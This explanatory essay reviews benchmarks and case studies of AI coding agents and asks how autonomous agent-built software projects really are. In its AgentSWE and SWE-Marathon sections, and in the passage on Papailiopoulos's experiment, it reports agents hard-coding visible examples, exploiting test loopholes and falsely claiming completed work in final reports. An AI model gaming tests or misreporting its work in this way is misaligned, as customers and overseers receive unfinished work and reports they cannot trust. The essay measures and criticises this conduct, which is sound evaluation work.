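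The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and any faults in the 362 unaudited problems would raise that share. Epoch AI's estimate of the flawed share was lower, at 5% to 10% of the set. METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, and found a good patch for only one of 27 issues. But they could reject a patch for its style, whereas the auditors checked whether a working solution could fail the tests.

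The best score on the benchmark at the time was 80.9%. A model that solved every other problem but none of those 82 would score 83.6%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. But models did solve some of the faulty problems, apparently because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

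Faults like these do less damage when agents can see the tests, because an agent can then simply name its function `get_annotation`.

### From 98% of the checks to 65% of the products

Most SWE-bench patches are small. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes much larger tasks, which the software company Replit uses to choose models for its own service. Agents build 17 web products, modelled on widely used software, through 241 feature requests. An AI agent then operates each finished product in a browser, following an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in total). A build counts as a success only if it passes all of its test plans.

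The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Much of this gap is arithmetic, as it was for Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests. If every check is independent and has the same chance of passing, the figures are:

| Chance of passing each check | All 10 pass | All 32 pass | All 100 pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
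| 90% | 35% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

With 32 checks at 98%, this simple model predicts that 52% of products will work completely. The best result was higher, at 65%, probably because failures cluster. One fault, such as a broken login page, can make several plans fail in the same product without affecting other products. If the 98% and the 65% belong to the same AI model, each faulty product failed about 1.8 plans on average.

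The gap is closing fast. Across three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working builds on the benchmark's public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. In the simple model, this means the chance of passing each check rose from about 90% to 98%. A seemingly sudden change in what agents can build may therefore come from a steady fall in the rate of small mistakes, in this case to about a fifth of its earlier level.

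Further progress may be easier than the same arithmetic makes it look. To get 90% of products completely right, a model would have to pass each check about 99.7% of the time, which means making only a sixth as many mistakes as at 98%. The model family in Catasta's comparison had just made an improvement nearly that large.

Passing every plan is a strict standard, and a product that fails one may still be useful, depending on the failure. An online shop could open with a misplaced button but not if it charged customers twice, though either fault might cause it to fail just one plan out of 32.

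Other benchmarks show a similar difference between nearly finished and finished work. In Google's *Leaderboard Archive* for Android programming, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solves 40.0% of tasks, but its average completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, is 80.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher completion rate, 85.6%, but fully solves 37.3%. The benchmark has just 30 tasks, so the difference in full solutions could easily be chance. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) has agents build whole web applications from written descriptions and tests them with a browser agent. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 83.52%, but Vals AI, which publishes the results, reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

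Ordinary tests are also poorly suited to judging whether an interface is pleasant or even usable. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a second agent operate the finished program on screen for four of its imitations of commercial products, including a spreadsheet and a chat service. The final score is the lower of the test result and the second agent's result, so a program that passes every test can still fail because of its interface.

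### When the requirements keep changing

Software that works now usually has to do something else later. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks, each a chain of five to 15 requests that build on the code the agent has already written. Each request is several hours of engineering work. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model.

Part of this result also comes from multiplying the success rates of the requests in each chain. A model would complete 18.5% of its chains if it succeeded on about 71% of requests and every chain had five, or on about 89% and every chain had 15.

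Tests for the first request also can't detect an early design decision that will be wrong for the fifth. One application in *FlowCheck* (2026) was a board with tasks arranged in columns, which the researchers later asked the agent to turn into a whiteboard with links between tasks. A program that stored each task only as a position in a column could pass every reasonable test of the first version, but it would have nowhere to store a task's place on the whiteboard or its links.

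*FlowCheck* tested three systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and the commercial service Lovable, by having each build four applications in four stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to an existing feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before generating anything, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. The study was small, the applications were simple, and nobody had first got them to pass a full set of tests. Still, it suggests how much a person can find by using a program with clear expectations in mind.

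### Two examples and six unseen cases

A customer who orders a program usually supplies a description and perhaps a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation by having coding agents build or extend other AI agents. For 20 of the 25 tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and it could submit its work repeatedly to see how it scored on the examples. The researchers then ran the final version on six held-out cases, which included parts of the requirement that the examples didn't show.

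Ten of these tasks required a completely new agent, such as one that translates scientific papers while keeping their layout. In 11 of the 50 runs on these tasks, the program's final score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100, but these 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. In one, the coding agent had written both examples directly into the program.

The drop from 90 to 9.9 doesn't measure such special-casing alone. The examples covered a small part of each requirement, so a program could handle them properly and still lack the rest. Many programs also ran unreliably. Of the 270 held-out runs of new agents that the researchers traced, 58% gave no valid result, usually because the program crashed or ran out of time.

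The other five tasks separate these effects better. In each, the coding agent had to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark, and the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some gap would appear even without overfitting, because the researchers kept the version with the best visible score, and a best score is partly luck. But luck doesn't explain the most extreme case, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that recognised types of task by keyword and followed a prepared plan for each type it had seen. The score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the held-out ones.

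Examples were still very useful. With no examples, all three attempts at the paper translator scored zero. The average was 34.3 with two examples and 33.2 with four, but three attempts per average are too few to conclude that more than two examples never help.

A coding agent's report on its own work can mislead a customer who doesn't check it. In nine of the 61 final reports that Wang and colleagues compared with the records, the agent claimed to have completed something that it hadn't. All nine claimed success, and no report that admitted a partial failure was found to be false. Customers therefore need to check the work when an agent reports no problems, though they can probably believe it when it admits one.

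Reading the code wasn't a good substitute for running it. A language model reviewed the source code of every new agent. It gave agents that scored zero in use an average of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others. These averages exclude the weakest model, which did badly on both measures. An experienced programmer might have noticed more, but people can also mistake code that looks finished for code that works.

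These scores come from a difficult set of tasks, and the newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol. They also vary a lot from one build to the next. Sol built the same extension three times under identical conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so a single build is weak evidence of what a model can do.

Agents also sometimes try to pass a test without doing the task. Desai and colleagues found such attempts in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, though their checks caught every such solution they identified.

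### People's code fails in use too

Human programmers also write code that passes its tests and then breaks, and SQLite's developers wrote many of their tests in response to such failures. Criticizing agents for this therefore requires comparing them with people.

METR's second study comes closest to providing a human baseline. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which had passed the tests. Before any correction, they rejected between half and two thirds of the AI patches that passed. The AI patches did worse, but much of their rejection rate reflects normal disagreement among maintainers rather than faults in the models' work.

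Even this comparison favours people. They usually revise their patches after reviewers comment, and the study used the final, merged versions of its 47 human patches. The maintainers may also have recognised some of them. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. In the earlier study, 14 of the 15 attempts lacked adequate tests.

For larger work, Desai and colleagues provide a human-written solution to each of their 20 tasks, so people can meet the standard given enough time. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. The agents had two to ten hours, and none of the 13 systems solved more than 30% of the tasks. These results don't show how well people would do in ten hours or how well agents would do in 400.

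A human programmer who gets each of 32 behaviours right 98% of the time also has only about an even chance of a flawless product. Companies try the product before release, fix the faults they find, and do the same again after customers complain. Agents can fix faults too, but someone or something has to notice them first.

A maintainer can do that for a small patch by reading it. The human patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average. Carlini's compiler is nearly 6,000 times as long, and few people would agree to review all of it as carefully. People are more likely to find its faults when they compile programs that the tests didn't include.

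## How can one judge how autonomous an agent-built project was?

People who call an agent-built program autonomous may be making any of three claims:

- Nobody stepped in while the agents were working.
- Nobody but the agents wrote the code.
- Nobody but the agents decided what counted as correct.

Early reports on Carlini's compiler tended not to separate these claims. Dogra's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* (2026) has "Zero Human Input" in the headline but "almost completely without human input" in the first paragraph. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) was more careful, describing "minimal supervision" and warning of "key caveats". The first claim is true of the individual sessions but not really of the whole two weeks, because Carlini kept adding tests. The second is true of the compiler. The third is false,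 because the project relied on GCC and existing test suites to settle many questions of correctness.

The claims are easier to separate in a smaller project. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, read about the compiler and had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. An emulator lets one kind of computer run programs made for another. Claude worked for 20 or 30 minutes without any prompts and wrote 1,200 lines of C. The emulator passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two demanding test programs for the Z80.

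The first two claims hold here, since antirez watched only to make sure Claude stayed off the internet. The third doesn't, because antirez had written a description of the emulator, used an earlier session to collect processor documentation, and supplied the test programs.

### What existing measures count

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by how far developers design an agent to work without its user. Its five levels are named after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the work with it. A consultant comments on what the agent plans and does. An approver only removes obstacles and signs off on important actions, and an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

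This scale measures autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask permission before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

The levels don't take account of tests or specifications. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts them, describes them as levels of "interaction design", meaning how people and agents divide control, review and responsibility, and using a test written ten years ago isn't an interaction in this sense. The level can also depend on the period one looks at. Carlini was an observer during each session, but over two weeks he watched for mistakes and added tests, which is closer to being a consultant, two levels down.

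Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a task alone, and a user on standby then gives it more help each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The result shows how much help the agent needs, which may be less than people usually give it. But someone has to supply the task and decide what counts as success.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people use Claude Code. The median turn, the time Claude works before it stops, was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from 25 in October. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a better model may finish the same work sooner. These figures do not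 count the tests or specifications that people supplied.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to the third claim. A language model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the decisions in each one and judged who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

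This measure can include a specification that the user writes during the session. It doesn't separately count decisions that other people made years earlier and recorded in tests. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out runs like the one that produced the C compiler.

METR's time horizons are a different measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026), a note by one of the method's main developers, warns that this isn't how long an AI can work independently, because agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do.

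METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring, and that the people who attempt them generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The instructions therefore help both people and agents, and the time horizon doesn't show how much either depended on them. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. METR notes that a time horizon of three years wouldn't show whether a model could do a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

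### Why fewer interruptions can mean more human input

People can often give an agent the same information either before a run or during it. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. When people interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A detailed specification and a good test suite would settle many of these points in advance. The run would then have fewer interventions, even though people had given the agent just as much information.

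Anthropic's later study fits this explanation. When the classifier rated a user an expert at the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Experts may choose different tasks, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value. Claude probably worked longer on its own partly because experts put more knowledge into their instructions.

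Something similar happened when antirez went on to emulate the ZX Spectrum, a home computer that used the Z80. Claude got the basic emulator working in about ten minutes but made mistakes emulating cassette loading. It couldn't easily run the emulator and watch the screen change as data arrived, so antirez had to steer it, including telling it how to reorganise part of the code. Later, when Claude added the old operating system CP/M, antirez tried the word processor WordStar and reported what didn't work, a job that test programs had done for the Z80.

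The comparison is only approximate because the tasks were different. Still, a project with no interventions can easily involve more human input than one with ten.

### Seven questions to ask

1. Who wrote the specification?
2. Which tests already existed, which did people write for the project, and which did agents write?
3. Did the agents have a reference implementation?
4. How often did people step in, and why?
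5. How many attempts failed?
6. Could the model have seen the original code in training?
7. Who repaired the result afterwards?

The prompts and instruction files are the best evidence of what people specified, but nobody has published them for the C compiler. Each of the compiler's 32 source directories contains a README, and the READMEs average 560 lines. The Shape of Code suggested that these looked like edited prompts, which would mean that people had specified the design in great detail. But according to Carlini, the agents were told to write extensive READMEs themselves so that they could get oriented in each new session. Without the prompts, an outsider has little chance of telling which explanation is right.

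A project's commit history shows when each test was added, and comparing the tests with older suites shows which ones the project reused. Lattner examined the compiler's history and found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture. But the history may not show whether a person or an agent made a change, because it identifies changes by account, and agents often work under a person's account. It also omits anything people kept elsewhere, such as a private harness.

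Logs of the agents' commands can show whether they used a reference implementation. What the harness let them do with it also matters. In ProgramBench, for example, Yang and colleagues used file permissions to stop agents from reading or decompiling the original programs.

The number of human interventions doesn't fully show how people helped an agent. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. They did this when they had an agent build a breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, because it couldn't find login details it already had. But they also report two dry runs and about eight hours of human work to set up the agent. Reporting only the one intervention would have left out most of the human work.

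Counting human interventions also gives a one-word answer the same weight as a day of debugging. METR cautions that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

Announcements usually describe the attempt that succeeded. If an agent succeeds once in ten runs on average, someone who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one success to announce. Readers could see the failures if developers published complete logs or committed before the first run to publishing every result. Benchmarks, by contrast, normally report every run. A single success can still show what is possible, which is what Kapoor and colleagues wanted to find out, but it isn't evidence that the agent is reliable.

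The question about training data is the hardest to answer from outside. antirez gave the emulator's code, without its history, to new sessions of Claude Code and Codex, told them it was probably stolen, and asked them to compare it with the major Z80 emulators. They found no evidence of copying. But a model can learn a design without copying any of the code. Lattner recognised LLVM's influence on the C compiler from its structure and from terms such as `Mem2Reg` and `GetElementPtr`, which LLVM's developers use.

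In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which ran ProgramBench with teams of agents, the instructions require an agent that recognises a program to rebuild it only from its observed behaviour. A log can show whether the agent looked up the source code but not whether it remembered it, so a log can't confirm that the agent followed this instruction.

The evidence about repairs is in the bug reports and the commits after release. As with ArtCraft, these may not show whether a person or an agent made a particular fix.

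### Running the project again without the tests

Held-out tests can't show how the agents would have done with no tests at all. Finding that out requires repeating the run without any tests, as Ma and colleagues did with the Fluent UI table. antirez suggested repeating the emulator experiment without documentation but hadn't found the time.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for large projects. For the C compiler, GCC could serve as an oracle even without the test suites, so a proper experiment would need four conditions: GCC and the test suites together, GCC alone, the test suites alone, and neither. Even three runs of each, a small sample, would cost about $240,000 at the original $20,000 a run.

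Researchers can also vary the amount of human help. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and submitted solutions that exploited loopholes in the goal. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the network could do calculations that weren't in its training examples. An account of only the guided attempt wouldn't have shown how much the guidance mattered.

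### Three projects compared

The table applies the seven questions to the C compiler, Grit, and a run from the original ProgramBench paper. "Undisclosed" means the people involved haven't released the information. "Not found" marks details that a project's public history might still reveal.

| Question | C compiler | Grit | A ProgramBench run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Goal and some design decisions from Carlini; full prompts undisclosed | Git's behaviour and Chacon's library design; full prompts not found | The original program's documentation and the benchmark's rules |
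| Tests | Existing suites, plus new tests by Carlini; agents' share not found | Git's 42,000, minus skipped parts; any new tests not found | Hidden; an agent wrote them, partly from developers' tests |
| Reference implementation | GCC | Git, including its source code | The original program, which agents could run but not read |
| Human intervention | New tests and stricter rules during the two weeks; number and hours undisclosed | Number and reasons not found | None |
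| Failed attempts | Earlier Claude models fell short; number of other runs undisclosed | Not found | All 1,800 runs reported; none solved a task |
| Original code in training | Very likely, for GCC and LLVM | Very likely, and agents had a copy anyway | Likely, since the programs are open source |
| Later repairs | Agents continued for a time; Regehr and Codex fixed 11 bugs | Planned at release; who made them not found | None; graded as submitted |

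ProgramBench fits the first two claims best, because nobody could help an agent during the run or write code for it. It doesn't fit the third, because people decided how the original program should behave.

Chacon wanted a useful library and had no particular reason to record every prompt, so the gaps in Grit's record don't mean that he intervened a lot. But someone who wants to cite Grit as evidence of autonomy would need those prompts.

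### Translation or engineering?

People who agree on these facts may still disagree about what inherited tests mean for a project's autonomy. Lattner makes the best case that projects like the C compiler are closer to translation than to creation. He argues that current AI systems do well when success is easy to measure, for example by whether a program compiles or passes tests. Invention is different, he says, because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." Compilers advanced in the past when people found new ways to represent and optimise programs, and he sees nothing like that in Claude's compiler.

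"Translation" describes decompilation almost literally. It fits ProgramBench less well, because the agents copy what a program does without seeing its code, so they have much less guidance on how to write it and often produce something quite different. Yang and colleagues examined 207 runs in which the agents' programs passed at least 75% of the tests. The median program had 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Some of the difference in length is presumably due to missing features. But across all the runs, agents chose a different programming language from the original half the time.

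Even if "translation" is the right word, it is a weak criticism. Lattner calls it "ridiculous" to fault the compiler for drawing on earlier ones, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang.

His argument is stronger as a warning about predicting results on other projects. Kapoor and colleagues report that people who later analyzed vinext, Cloudflare's version of Next.js, doubted the result would carry over to other kinds of software, because human-built tests and infrastructure had mattered so much. Even ten successful projects with excellent test suites would be weak evidence that a project without tests would succeed.

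antirez takes nearly the opposite view of what agents should get. He found it odd that Carlini's agents had no processor documentation or papers on compiler design, which a human team would have looked up first. His advice is to think about "what a human would need". Human programmers, he points out, often download several existing programs and read them closely before writing their own, which is less strict than the rules he set for Claude.

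He also argues that Claude wasn't just reproducing code from memory. It built the emulator a few groups of instructions at a time, made mistakes and debugged them. If models simply reproduced their training data, the C compiler's agents shouldn't have had so much trouble with the assembler, which is a fairly mechanical program. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but it is compatible with Lattner's view that the model had learned its designs from existing compilers.

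antirez was giving practical advice rather than defining autonomy, but his standard suggests a definition: an agent is autonomous if it needs no more help than a person would need for the same job. METR's time horizons rest on a similar comparison. The standard is fair, and it can also count against agents. Carlini thought Claude needed nearly perfect tests. Good engineers often manage with much weaker tests, because they notice when passing them isn't what the customer wanted. If an agent needs a better suite than a person would, the extra tests are extra help.

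What a person would need also depends on the job. An engineer hired to rewrite Git would get Git's tests on the first day, so giving them to agents doesn't make Grit less impressive as a rewrite. Git's first developers had no such suite, and much of their job was deciding what Git should do. Grit is evidence that agents can do most of the work of rewriting Git, but they haven't yet tried the job its first developers had.
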